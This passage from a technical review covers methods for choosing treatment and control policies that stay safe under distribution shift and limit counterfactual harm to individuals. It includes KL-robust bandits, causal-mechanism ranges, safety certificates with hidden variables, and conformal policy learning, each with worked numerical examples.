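The methods above learn what is safe by trying actions and seeing the results. A hospital chain opening a clinic in a new city must choose a policy before it has results from there. It may know which variables affect which, because the biology is the same everywhere, but not how strongly. From 2020, researchers tried to work out how badly a policy learned in one place could do in another.

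### The worst case near the data

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a firm that has learned from its American sales which products to recommend and now wants to sell in Europe. The mix of customers may be different there, and customers with the same recorded traits may also respond differently. The firm can't list all the possible reasons in advance, so the method considers every distribution P within a set distance δ of the training distribution P₀:

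worst-case value of π = min E_P[Y(π)] over all P with D(P‖P₀) ≤ δ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) under P. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The method then chooses a policy by maximin.

The minimum covers infinitely many distributions, but it equals the solution of a problem with a single unknown, α:

max over α ≥ 0 of { −α ln E_P₀[exp(−Y(π)/α)] − αδ }

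The solution also gives the worst distribution, which is the training data with each case weighted in proportion to exp(−Y/α), so bad outcomes count for more. Suppose a hospital assigned a treatment by coin flip, 70% of treated patients recovered, and the hospital is considering treating everyone at the new clinic. With δ = 0.2, the best α is about 0.78. Each patient who recovered then counts as 0.56 of a patient and each one who didn't counts as 2.02, so the worst-case recovery rate is 0.7 × 0.56 = 39%. With δ = 0.02, the worst-case rate is 61%.

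With high probability, the learned policy's worst-case value falls short of the best worst-case value of any candidate policy by at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of logged records. No method can achieve a faster rate. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the probability of each logged action, that no hidden confounder influenced those actions, and that every action and every outcome had some minimum probability. The printed constants are so large that, for a hospital choosing between treating everyone and treating nobody, the bound at 95% confidence is uninformative below about 8.2 million records and requires 3.3 billion to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points. The method needs far fewer records in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

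The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the new city lies within δ of the old ones. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of δ "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure", and suggest two ways to make it. A firm with data from several places can measure how far apart they are. It can also treat robustness as insurance and choose the largest δ that keeps the loss of worst-case value within a set limit.

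Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on data from 180,002 Michigan voters in an experiment before the August 2006 primary election. The experiment had randomly assigned voters to receive no letter or one of four, the strongest of which warned people that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. The reward was 1 for a vote, minus a penalty of 0.30 to 0.38 that depended on the letter. They left out each of 101 cities in turn, learned a policy from the rest and evaluated it on the missing city. The fifth percentile of the cities' results was −0.110 for the ordinary policy and −0.068 for the robust one with δ = 0.3, and the averages were similar. With δ = 0.4, an example policy sent almost nobody a letter, because sending nothing had the least variable reward.

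### Worlds that could not occur

A single distance measures all changes in the data in the same way, whatever their cause. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are younger, and treatment leads to recovery in 90% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones, which gives the same 70% overall. In the worst distribution for δ = 0.2, the share of older patients rises to 65%, and the recovery rates fall to 71% among younger patients and 22% among older ones. The reweighting depends only on the outcome, so it changes everything related to the outcome at once.

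The hospital may have knowledge that the KL set cannot use. For example, if a census shows that the new city has the same age mix, and the only doubt is whether 40% or 50% of older patients recover, the worst case is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, not 39%.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) shows how a set of distributions that ignores causal structure can include impossible ones. In its example, whether doctors order a laboratory test depends on the patient's disease and age. Changing how often they order it doesn't change patients' ages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of tested patients and 40% of untested ones are over 65. If an analyst raises the share tested from 50% to 90% and keeps those two percentages fixed, the share of patients over 65 rises from 60% to 76%. The result is a valid probability distribution, but no change in testing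 could produce it. To avoid this, the analyst has to change the rule by which doctors order tests, given disease and age, and leave the ages as they are.

The KL set is also too small in one respect, because it only reweights cases that the training distribution allows. A clinic with patients older than any in the records therefore lies outside it for every δ. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, by Avery and colleagues, gives negative ages as an example of what distance-based sets may include. A KL set can't include them unless the training distribution does, but they can occur in a set based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses this distance.

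### From a graph to a range of mechanisms

Avery and colleagues replace the single distance with a separate range for each uncertain mechanism. The graph makes this possible because it splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

P(all variables) = Π P(Wᵢ | parents of Wᵢ) × Π P₀(Vⱼ | parents of Vⱼ)

The W's are the variables whose mechanisms may change, and the V's keep the mechanisms they had in the training data. The method has four steps:

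1. Find the mechanisms that vary. The analyst may know them already. Otherwise she pools the training data with data from another place or period, labels each record with its source, and tests whether each variable is independent of the label given its parents. Patients at a second clinic may have higher cholesterol only because they are older. If people of the same age have the same cholesterol at both clinics, that mechanism hasn't changed.
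2. Set the ranges. She fits a linear equation for each varying mechanism to each subgroup, such as each city. The smallest and largest fitted values become the limits for every coefficient, every intercept or noise average, and every noise spread.
3. Find the worst case. An optimiser searches these ranges for the values that give the lowest average outcome.
4. Choose the policy that does best under those worst-case values.

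The third step solves a mathematical program, minimising one quantity subject to limits on others. This is hard because the equations along a chain of causes multiply unknown numbers together. Avery and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and adjust its limits. They prove that the replacement is exact if no variable is negative, so they rescale all data to lie between 0 and 1.

The program is only approximate for yes-or-no variables because it replaces the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns a score into a probability, with three straight segments. In the paper's example, the program gives a probability of 0.20 for a score of −2, but the true value is 0.12. If the variable is recovery, the program overstates a low recovery rate by eight percentage points, which can make a decision look safer than it is.

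### A case with two variables

Suppose LDL cholesterol (X) affects a health score (Y), both scaled from 0 to 1, through Y = 0.9 + βX. Average LDL is 0.8 without a drug and lower with it, and the drug's side effects cost 0.1 on the health score. Three existing clinics give different fits:

| | β | Average LDL with the drug | Score with the drug | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
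| Clinic 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Clinic 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Worst values combined | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The method lets β range from −0.5 to −0.1 and LDL under the drug from 0.3 to 0.4. The worst case is β = −0.5 and LDL = 0.4. The score is then 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.60 with the drug and 0.50 without it, so the policy is to prescribe the drug. Its average score will be at least 0.60 in any clinic whose mechanisms lie within these ranges.

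The policy isn't safe relative to a baseline of no drug, because at a clinic like the first it would lower the average score from 0.82 to 0.76. The drug's score is lowest when β is −0.5, because high cholesterol then does the most damage, but its advantage over no drug is smallest when β is −0.1, because lowering cholesterol then helps least. An analyst who wants a baseline guarantee therefore has to run the program on the difference between the two policies' scores, and can't reuse the worst case for the drug's score alone.

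In the four-part form, the quantity is a policy's average outcome, and the models are all those with the given graph and equations within the fitted ranges. The paper states no probability because it treats these ranges as correct. The main assumptions are that the analyst knows the parents of every uncertain variable and that linear equations describe the mechanisms well enough.

### The synthetic and voting experiments

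Avery and colleagues compared their causal method with the KL method and with a "factored" version that has separate distances for people's traits and for their outcomes. Their synthetic data had ten variables, and the action affected one of them. The coefficients mostly varied between −3 and 3. They measured bias as the estimated worst-case outcome minus the actual one. The causal method had the least bias, and its advantage grew with the range of possible mechanisms.

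The causal method also learned policies whose results varied less than those of the KL method. The factored method never settled on a policy, and the KL method didn't either when the data had a little noise or the relationships were nonlinear. The causal method still produced policies for nonlinear data, but they were worse than for linear data, and much worse when the outcome was a wave-like function of its causes.

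The voting experiment used five Michigan cities for training and five others for testing. The method was given the traits of voters in the test cities but not whether they voted. The researchers learned the graph with the PC algorithm, ruled out impossible arrows (a vote can't affect an earlier election), and chose unclear arrow directions by the most common result across several runs. The reward was a vote minus an invented printing cost that differed between cities. The causal method again estimated the worst city's result with the least bias.

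The learned policy, however, did no better than its rivals on the voting data, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. A policy depends only on how the actions compare, and an estimate can be far too low for every letter and still rank the letters correctly. The paper proves that only the parts of the outcome equation that involve the action can affect the best policy, so most of what the causal model gets right is irrelevant to the choice. That accuracy does matter when deciding whether the best policy is safe enough to use.

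A method with low bias can still overestimate safety. If its estimates of the worst case are 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half, its average bias is zero, but it overstates the worst case half the time. A method that is always 0.3 too low has a large bias but never overstates the worst case. The comparison therefore shows that the causal estimates are more accurate than the KL ones, which were too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the causal estimates are reliable lower bounds.

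The benchmark in the synthetic test was also too lenient. The researchers treated the lowest result among 1,000 randomly generated datasets as the actual worst case. If an outcome depends on five independent coefficients, only one random draw in 100,000 puts all five in the worst tenth of their ranges. The actual worst case is then usually lower than the benchmark, so an estimate with no measured bias would be too high.

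They also tested wrong graphs by moving a randomly chosen share of the arrows to other variables. The more arrows they moved, the more the bias varied between runs, because some changes hardly mattered and others did a lot of damage. Leaving out some of the uncertain variables had a similar effect. An analyst with a wrong graph therefore can't count on the error being in the cautious direction. Assuming the wrong type of noise distribution made little difference.

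### Ranges that cover only what has already varied

The limits are the lowest and highest values among the places in the data. Suppose the new city is a random draw from the same population as five old ones. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction then gives a 1 in 6 chance that the new city's true coefficient lies below the whole range, ignoring errors in the fits. The analyst would need 19 old cities to reduce that chance to 5%. Adding more old cities does not help if the new city differs in kind from them, for instance because a new drug has changed how patients respond.

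The independence tests can make this worse. A test on little data rarely finds a difference, and the method treats a mechanism as fixed when the test finds none, so weaker evidence can shrink the uncertainty set. An analyst with few records would do better to start by treating every mechanism as uncertain and fix only those she has separate reasons to trust.

Comparing cities doesn't reveal hidden confounding either. If doctors in all three clinics favoured patients with better prospects, the three fits might agree closely, and the range would be narrow and wrong. The voting experiment avoided this problem by assigning letters at random. With ordinary records, the analyst would also need a limit on the hidden confounding, such as Γ.

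### Worst cases that may not occur together

In the clinic example, the combined worst case takes β from the third clinic and the drug's effect on LDL from the first, though no clinic had both. The guarantee of 0.60 is therefore lower than 0.65, the lowest score observed with the drug. Avery and colleagues assume that any worst-case mechanism can occur together with any other. This assumption errs on the side of caution and may partly make up for ranges that are too narrow.

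It can also lead to a worse policy. Suppose the new city will resemble one of two old ones. Drug A cures 70% of patients in the first and 40% in the second, and drug B cures 50% and 60%. The combined worst case gives A 40% and B 50%, so the method prescribes B to everyone and guarantees 50%. Giving A to a randomly chosen quarter of patients and B to the rest cures 55% in either city:

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.55 and 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55

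The mixture is better because A does well where B does badly. The combined worst case leaves out this relationship, so it gives no reason to hedge.

### Finding the worst case before the policy

The KL method recalculates the worst distribution for each policy it considers. Avery and colleagues calculate it once, under the actions in the data, and then choose the policy. This order is valid only if the same mechanisms are worst for every policy, and the paper offers a proof that they are.

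In simple cases, this follows from the signs of the variables. If Y = βX and X is never negative, lowering β can never raise Y, so the lowest β is worst whatever the action does to X. If X could be negative, the highest β would be worst for actions that make X negative and the lowest β for the others. Mechanisms that differ between actions are not a problem, because the method assumes all their worst values occur together.

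Another step in the printed proof is that a new policy can't reveal anything worse, because the training data contain every value the actions can produce. This step can fail when the requirement that no variable be negative limits the coefficients. Suppose a health score is 0.3 − b₁X₁ − b₂X₂, with b₁ and b₂ each between 0 and 0.3. Drug A raises X₁ from 0 to 1, drug B does the same to X₂, and some patients take both. Since their score can't be negative, b₁ + b₂ can be at most 0.3. If most patients in the data took A, the program finds b₁ = 0.3 and b₂ = 0 as the worst case, and B appears harmless with a score of 0.3. But the worst case for B is b₂ = 0.3, which gives a score of 0.

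After choosing a policy, an analyst can check for this with one more run of the program, using that policy's actions in place of the recorded ones. If the worst-case value falls, the first worst case was not the right one for this policy, and the lower figure is the one to report.

### Staying safe over many steps

All of these methods treat each decision separately, but a driver makes many decisions in a row. A car can be within the current speed limit but going too fast to slow down in time for the next one. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, study such sequences when a hidden variable, such as how slippery the road is, affects both what the recorded drivers did and what happened next. A safety certificate is a test that a controller applies to an action before taking it.

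The records can greatly overstate how safe an action is. In one example, conditions are good half the time, and an action keeps the system safe with probability 1 in good conditions and 0.1 in bad ones. The human operators, who can see the conditions, take the action half the time when conditions are good and never when they are bad, so the action was safe every time in the records. A controller that can't see the conditions and always takes the action keeps the system safe for one step with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

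The certificate starts from a reference policy π. Let Ψ(x, t) be the probability that the system stays safe from time t to the end of the run, H, if it is in state x and π makes all the remaining decisions. An action u passes the test if

E[ Ψ(Xₜ₊₁, t + 1) | Xₜ, u ] ≥ Ψ(Xₜ, t)

In words, taking u now and following π afterwards must be at least as safe as following π from now on. Suppose π brakes or accelerates with equal probability, and the chance of staying safe is 0.96 after braking and 0.84 after accelerating. Then Ψ is 0.90, and only braking passes the test. At least one action always passes, because the safest action can't be less safe than the average over π's actions.

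Jing and Nakahira prove that if Ψ exceeds 1 − ε at the start and every action passes the test, then for each time t, if π took over at t, the system would stay safe from then to the end with probability at least 1 − ε. Their proof also supports the more useful conclusion that, under the same conditions, the controller itself keeps the system safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof counts a system that has once been unsafe as permanently unsafe, and shows that the average of Ψ never falls from one step to the next. At the end of the run π has no decisions left to make, so the average of Ψ equals the probability that the controller kept the system safe throughout.

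This guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy π is. If π would keep the system safe with probability 0.6, the certificate guarantees only 0.6, even if a more careful policy could reach 0.99. The test can also be stricter than the user needs. If the system happens to reach a state where Ψ is 0.99, every later action has to preserve that level on average, even if the user would have accepted 0.80.

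### Computing the certificate from biased records

The records don't include the hidden variable, so they can't be used to estimate how it changes the next state. The certificate requires only the average over that variable, which can sometimes be identified from the records and the graph. Jing and Nakahira calculate this average with Pearl's front-door adjustment, which uses a mediator, a recorded variable that carries the whole effect of the action on the next state and that the hidden variable does not influence directly.

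Suppose the road is dry half the time and icy otherwise. Drivers press the accelerator 80% of the time on dry road and 20% of the time on ice. The car records whether engine power rises, which happens after 90% of presses and 10% of the time without one, whatever the road is like. The car stays safe unless power rises on ice, where it stays safe 20% of the time. In the records, the car was safe after 86% of presses. The adjustment works as follows:

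- When power rose, the car stayed safe 84% of the time if the driver had pressed the accelerator and 36% if not. Each kind of driver makes up half the records, so the average is 60%.
- When power didn't rise, the car always stayed safe.
- Pressing the accelerator makes power rise 90% of the time, so the probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 64%.

This figure is correct for a controller that presses the accelerator without seeing the road. If ice also affected whether power rose, for example through a traction-control system, the calculation would give a wrong answer without any warning.

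The theory also assumes that, given the visible state, the hidden variable is independent of everything that happened before. In effect, the variable takes a new random value at every step. Ice that lasts for the whole journey breaks this assumption unless the visible state reveals it, and so does a patient's unrecorded genetic trait. One of the paper's motivating examples, a child who runs out from behind a bus, also fits the assumption poorly, because a child who is behind the bus at one moment is usually still there the next.

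The only test was a simulated drive of ten steps with a changing speed limit and a risk tolerance of 20%. The recorded drivers braked harder on slippery road, and the controller accelerated as hard as the certificate allowed. Over 100 batches of 100 drives, the certificate met its safety target, while a standard method called a control barrier function did not. But Jing and Nakahira gave the certificate unbiased safety probabilities for each action, whereas the standard method used the biased records. The test shows that the certificate works when its inputs are right and that biased inputs can make a standard method fail, but not how well the certificate would work with probabilities learned from the records.

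Small errors in those probabilities can add up. If each one may be wrong by 0.01, an action that passes the test can be up to 0.02 less safe than following the reference policy. Over ten steps the loss can reach 0.20, so a run that starts with a safety probability of 0.95 is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of only 0.75.

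## Guarantees against harm to individuals (from 2022)

In 2022, researchers proposed formal definitions of counterfactual harm. A policy can cause this harm to some people even when it raises the average outcome. Others have since looked for policies that provably limit it, which is difficult mainly because even an unlimited randomised trial doesn't show how many people a treatment harms.

### What a trial leaves open

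Suppose a perfect trial finds that 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% without it. Let a be the share of patients who recover either way, b the share who recover only with the treatment, and h the share who recover only without it. The remaining patients don't recover either way. Then

a + b = 0.70 and a + h = 0.50

Subtracting gives b − h = 0.20, which is the average effect. The trial determines this difference but not b or h. The share harmed, h, can't exceed the share who recover without the treatment (0.50) or the share who don't recover with it (0.30), so it can be anything from 0 to 0.30. The treatment could therefore help 20 patients in every hundred and harm nobody, or help as many as 50 and harm 30. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the general form of these bounds, for any two recovery rates.

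The causal graph is known here, since it has a single arrow from treatment to recovery and random assignment excludes hidden confounders. The mechanism is uncertain because the trial shows how often patients recover with and without the treatment, but not whether the same patients recover in both cases. Enrolling more patients would not resolve this. The range of possible harm rates shrinks to a single number only if one of the two options has a certain outcome. If nobody recovers without the treatment, for example, the treatment can't prevent anyone's recovery.

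Records confounded by doctors' unrecorded knowledge can sometimes narrow the range for h. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain a result that Tian and Pearl published in 2000. Suppose 80% of patients recover when doctors choose whom to treat, while 70% would recover if everyone were treated. Then at least 10% of patients recover under the doctors' choices but would not if treated. The doctors must have left these patients untreated, so h is at least 0.10.

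### Harm as a counterfactual comparison

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it. These patients make up 10% of the total if the people treatment 2 kills were as likely as other patients to survive untreated.

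The definition compares a person's outcome y under action a with the outcome Y_ā that she would have had under a default action ā, such as no treatment:

h(a, y) = E[ max{0, U(ā, Y_ā) − U(a, y)} | a, y ]

U is the person's utility. Taking the maximum with zero counts only losses, and swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.30 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.40 and a harm of 0.10, so both improve survival by 0.30. To tell them apart, Richens and colleagues maximise E[U] − λE[h], where λ is the extra weight on harm. Any λ above zero favours treatment 1.

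Ordinary risk aversion is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can resize the investment, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return in every case. If the assistant penalises variance, it never makes that trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because resizing or cancelling always scores higher. Penalising harm instead never leads it to lower the expected return.

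### Why outcome data are not enough

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is "factual" if it depends only on the action, the person's traits and the outcome that occurs, as standard machine-learning objectives do. They prove that for every factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes can make maximising the objective lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the system retrains after the change. The theorem applies when there are a default action and two others, and the best outcome under each action is better for the person than the worst outcome under any other.

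The two treatments show why. Suppose a designer adds a penalty for deaths under treatment 2, so the system picks treatment 1. Now suppose the treatments swap roles, so that treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the objective has the same value for each treatment as before, and the system still picks treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

In this example, a harm-averse system would change its choice only if it knew about the swap, which survival data can't reveal. The proof that the objective with λ is never strictly harmful assumes that the system knows the full structural causal model. The theorem also shows only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely.

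The practical example is a model of how much the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms, fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The average reduction is largest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose is 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, small gains in average benefit come with large increases in harm, so giving up 2% of the average benefit reduces expected harm by 90%, and giving up 0.2% halves it. These harm figures depend on the assumption that a patient's random variation would be the same at every dose, which the trials can't confirm.

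### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a simple comparison with the alternative fails when something else would have caused the same damage. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died anyway, so the comparison finds no harm. Under their definition, an action harms a person if

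- her outcome is worse than a default level of utility, which the analyst has to choose and justify; and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

When deciding what caused the outcome, the analyst may hold other facts at their actual values. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing harmed them.

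The two definitions can give different rates of harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would otherwise have died of the disease. It harms 10% of patients under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, but all 20% under the definition of Beckers and colleagues if survival is the default.

The default utility also separates harm from a failure to help. Someone who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs leaves him worse off than if he had received them, but harms him only if he had reason to expect them. Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default utility. If that action is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them by definition can't cause harm, even if the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues count the reaction as harm.

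Richens and colleagues reply with a more general version of their definition, which measures harm along chosen causal paths and can handle cases like the drone. Beckers and colleagues think the choice of paths gives the analyst too much freedom. Richens and colleagues also say that some harmless actions count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it is too hard to compute except in small models. It can't be applied to their dose model, where doses and outcomes vary continuously. The guarantees that follow all use the counterfactual comparison, which trial data can at least bound.

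### The objection to unobservable harm

Dawid and Senn call decisions based on such comparisons "dangerously misguided". If a hospital treats a patient whenever people with her recorded traits recover more often with the treatment, no other rule based on those traits can produce more recoveries. A rule that departs from this one to avoid possible harm therefore produces fewer. In the trial above, refusing the treatment would mean 20 fewer recoveries per hundred patients, to protect between 0 and 30 people whom nobody could identify, even afterwards.

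The dispute matters only if harm has extra weight. Suppose harming one patient counts as much as helping w others. The treatment is worthwhile if b > wh. In the worst case, b is 0.50 and h is 0.30, so the hospital should treat if w is below 5/3, whatever the true h. For larger w, the decision can depend on h, which the trial doesn't reveal.

Sarvet and Stensrud question the extra weight. One patient may die because a doctor treated her and another because a doctor didn't, and both die from the wrong decision. They also argue that decisions in medical ethics are often based on risks. A doctor who prescribes one of two treatments with equal average results meets the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. Their "interventionist" definition therefore counts a treatment as harmful only if it lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same known traits,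 which a trial can measure.

Mueller and Pearl objected to leaving counterfactuals out of such decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that analyses with and without counterfactuals always agree about harm, so both sides would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The argument about lost recoveries doesn't apply to the two treatments with equal survival rates, because choosing the harmless one doesn't reduce survival. The objection to unobservable quantities is also weaker against a limit on the worst-case share of patients harmed, because that share depends only on recovery rates that a trial measures. However, such a limit can still reduce the number of patients who recover.

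### The worst case for each kind of patient

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, build on a bound that Kallus derived in 2022. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the recovery rates with and without treatment among people with traits x. The largest possible share harmed among them is

γ(x) = min{ 1 − μ₁(x), μ₀(x) }

This bound is sharp, and averaging it over the population often gives a lower figure than the overall recovery rates do. Suppose a blood test divides the trial's patients into two equal groups:

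| Patients | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Largest possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| Negative test | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| All, using the test | 70% | 50% | 22.5% |
| All, ignoring the test | 70% | 50% | 30% |

If the hospital will accept harm to at most 2.5% of all patients, it can treat everyone with a positive test, since half of 5% is 2.5%. Overall recovery is then 67.5%, compared with 70% if it treated all patients, but the greatest possible harm falls from 22.5% of patients to 2.5%.

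Jin and Egami show that the rule with the highest average outcome under such a limit ranks people by their average gain divided by γ(x). The ratio is 0.35/0.05 = 7 for patients with a positive test and 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 for the others. The rule treats people starting with the highest ratio, until it reaches the limit or the average gain is no longer positive.

### Treating each decision as a test

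The calculation assumes that the hospital knows the recovery rates for every kind of patient. With a finite trial and many traits, its estimates may be badly wrong. Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, keeps the guarantee even then. For each new person, it tests the hypothesis that the treatment would harm her, and it treats her only if the data give enough evidence against this. The method works as follows:

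1. Use part of the trial data to estimate the recovery rates, and from these give everyone a score. A low score means a large expected gain relative to the possible harm.
2. In the rest of the data, flag everyone whom the treatment might harm, which means treated people who didn't recover and untreated people who did.
3. For each kind of person, keep only the trial group that should have fewer flags. For patients with a positive test, this is the treated group, where 5% have flags, compared with 60% of the untreated group.
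4. Count the flagged people among those kept whose scores are no higher than the new person's, and calculate p = (1 + this count) / (1 + the number of people kept).
5. Treat the new person if p is at most α, the harm rate that the user accepts, and her estimated gain is positive.

Only one outcome can be observed for each person, but that is enough for a flag. The test flags treated people who don't recover and untreated people who do. Anyone the treatment harms recovers only without it, so the test flags her in either group. It also flags many people the treatment doesn't harm, which makes it cautious. Using only the group with fewer flags removes some of this excess.

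Suppose 399 people remain after the third step and α is 5%. The method treats the new person only if at most 19 flagged people have scores as low as hers, because (1 + 19)/400 = 5%. Imagine we knew which of the 400 people, including her, the treatment would harm. If she is one of them and the method treats her, she must be among the 20 harmed people with the lowest scores, because all the other harmed people have flags. At most 20 of the 400 can be in that position. In a balanced trial, she is equally likely to be any of the 400, so the probability that the method treats her and the treatment harms her is at most 20/400, or 5%.

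This proves that, for any sample size,

P( the policy treats the person and Y(1) < Y(0) ) ≤ α

Y(1) and Y(0) are her outcomes with and without the treatment. The proof doesn't require accurate estimates of the recovery rates. Bad estimates may lead the method to treat the wrong people or too few, but they don't raise the harm rate above α. The guarantee holds for every distribution of yes-or-no outcomes, provided that the trial assigned treatment at random, the new person comes from the same population, and one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. If the trial used unequal but known treatment probabilities, suitable weights preserve the guarantee.

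As in Avery and colleagues' trial method, the probability is an average over possible datasets and covers everyone, not just those treated. If α is 5% and the policy treats ten people in every hundred, the guarantee allows the policy to harm five of those ten. Treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the guarantee, even if the treatment harmed all of them. The guarantee also doesn't count people who would have benefited but didn't get the treatment. Jin and Egami note that running the method within a subgroup limits the harm rate for that subgroup, so a policy can't concentrate its harm there.

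### From trials to ordinary records

With observational data, the analyst has to estimate how likely each person was to get the treatment. Jin and Egami do this with a model, then adjust the weights so that the people kept for the test match the whole sample on two summary measures. The guarantee becomes asymptotic and holds if either the model of who gets treated or the model of outcomes is right. If the errors of both models shrink like n^(−1/4), any excess over α shrinks like n^(−1/2).

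This version also assumes no hidden confounders. If doctors gave the treatment mainly to patients they could tell would do well, too few treated patients would have flags, and the method could assign treatment to people who shouldn't get it.

In simulated trials with 500 to 2,000 people and a 10% limit, Jin and Egami's method kept the harm rate close to the limit, and three other methods clearly exceeded it. One of those was not designed to limit harm. Another assumes that people who do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it. The simulations deliberately reversed this pattern to create the worst case, so the comparison shows what can happen when the assumption fails, not how often it fails in practice. With simulated observational data, Jin and Egami's method stayed within its limit when one of its two models was wrong and moderately exceeded it in a test where both were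 wrong.

### Persuading people out of conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami also applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation with ChatGPT. Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 afterwards as a good outcome, so the treatment harmed anyone who would have ended below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. They set the limit at 2.5% and tested the policies on 667 people.

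| Policy | People treated | Belief below 50 afterwards | Estimated upper bound on share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Conformal, for the best average outcome | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Conformal, for the most people treated | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

The two overall rates alone, 27.4% and 10.0%, would give an upper bound of 10% for treating everyone. Using the participants' traits lowered this bound to 3.9%.

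Jin and Egami say that treating everyone violates the limit, but 3.9% estimates the largest share of people who could have been harmed. The actual share could be much lower, so the data only fail to rule out a violation. The estimates also have standard errors of about one percentage point, so a single test group of this size can't clearly distinguish 2.5% from 3.9%. The safer policy made the average outcome about two percentage points worse.

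### Sequences of decisions

Doctors treating sepsis make a series of choices, each of which affects the patient's next state. After a bad result, they may ask whether other choices would have been better for that patient. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) bounds the answer over all causal models that fit the known probabilities of moving between states.

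Suppose a patient got worse after taking a drug, which happens to 40% of patients in her state, and 80% of such patients would improve on another drug. In a hundred patients, 40 get worse on the first drug and 80 would improve on the second. At least 20 patients must be in both groups, so the chance that this patient would have improved is between 20/40 and 1. In general, if the observed step had probability p and the other action leads to some outcome with probability q, the chance of that outcome is between

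max{0, q − (1 − p)} / p and min{1, q/p}

An earlier method got such bounds by optimising over every function from states and actions to next states. With ten states and four actions, there are 10⁴⁰ of these functions. Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas give the same bounds, then find the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over all probabilities within the bounds. Repeating the recorded actions would reproduce the recorded result, so the policy's worst-case expected reward is never below the reward obtained.

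The main version adds two assumptions. Under "counterfactual stability", changing the action can't change the observed outcome to another possible one unless the change multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Under "counterfactual monotonicity", observing an outcome can't make it less likely under a different action, and failing to observe a possible outcome can't make it more likely under that action.

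Stability is a poor assumption for anyone worried about individual harm. In the 70%/50% trial, failure to recover is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as common without the treatment as with it, and recovery is only 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 times as common. Stability therefore implies that any patient who didn't recover with the treatment wouldn't have recovered without it either, which makes h exactly zero by assumption. Lally and colleagues also give formulas without the two assumptions. Dropping both widened the average range from 0.138 to 0.140 in their sepsis problem and from 0.55 to 0.65 in their most random navigation problem.

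The experiments compare the robust policy with one based on a single causal model, the popular Gumbel-max model. The table gives the average worst-case reward over 100 recorded sequences of random actions.

| Problem | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Grid navigation, very random | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
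| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | −99 | −221 |

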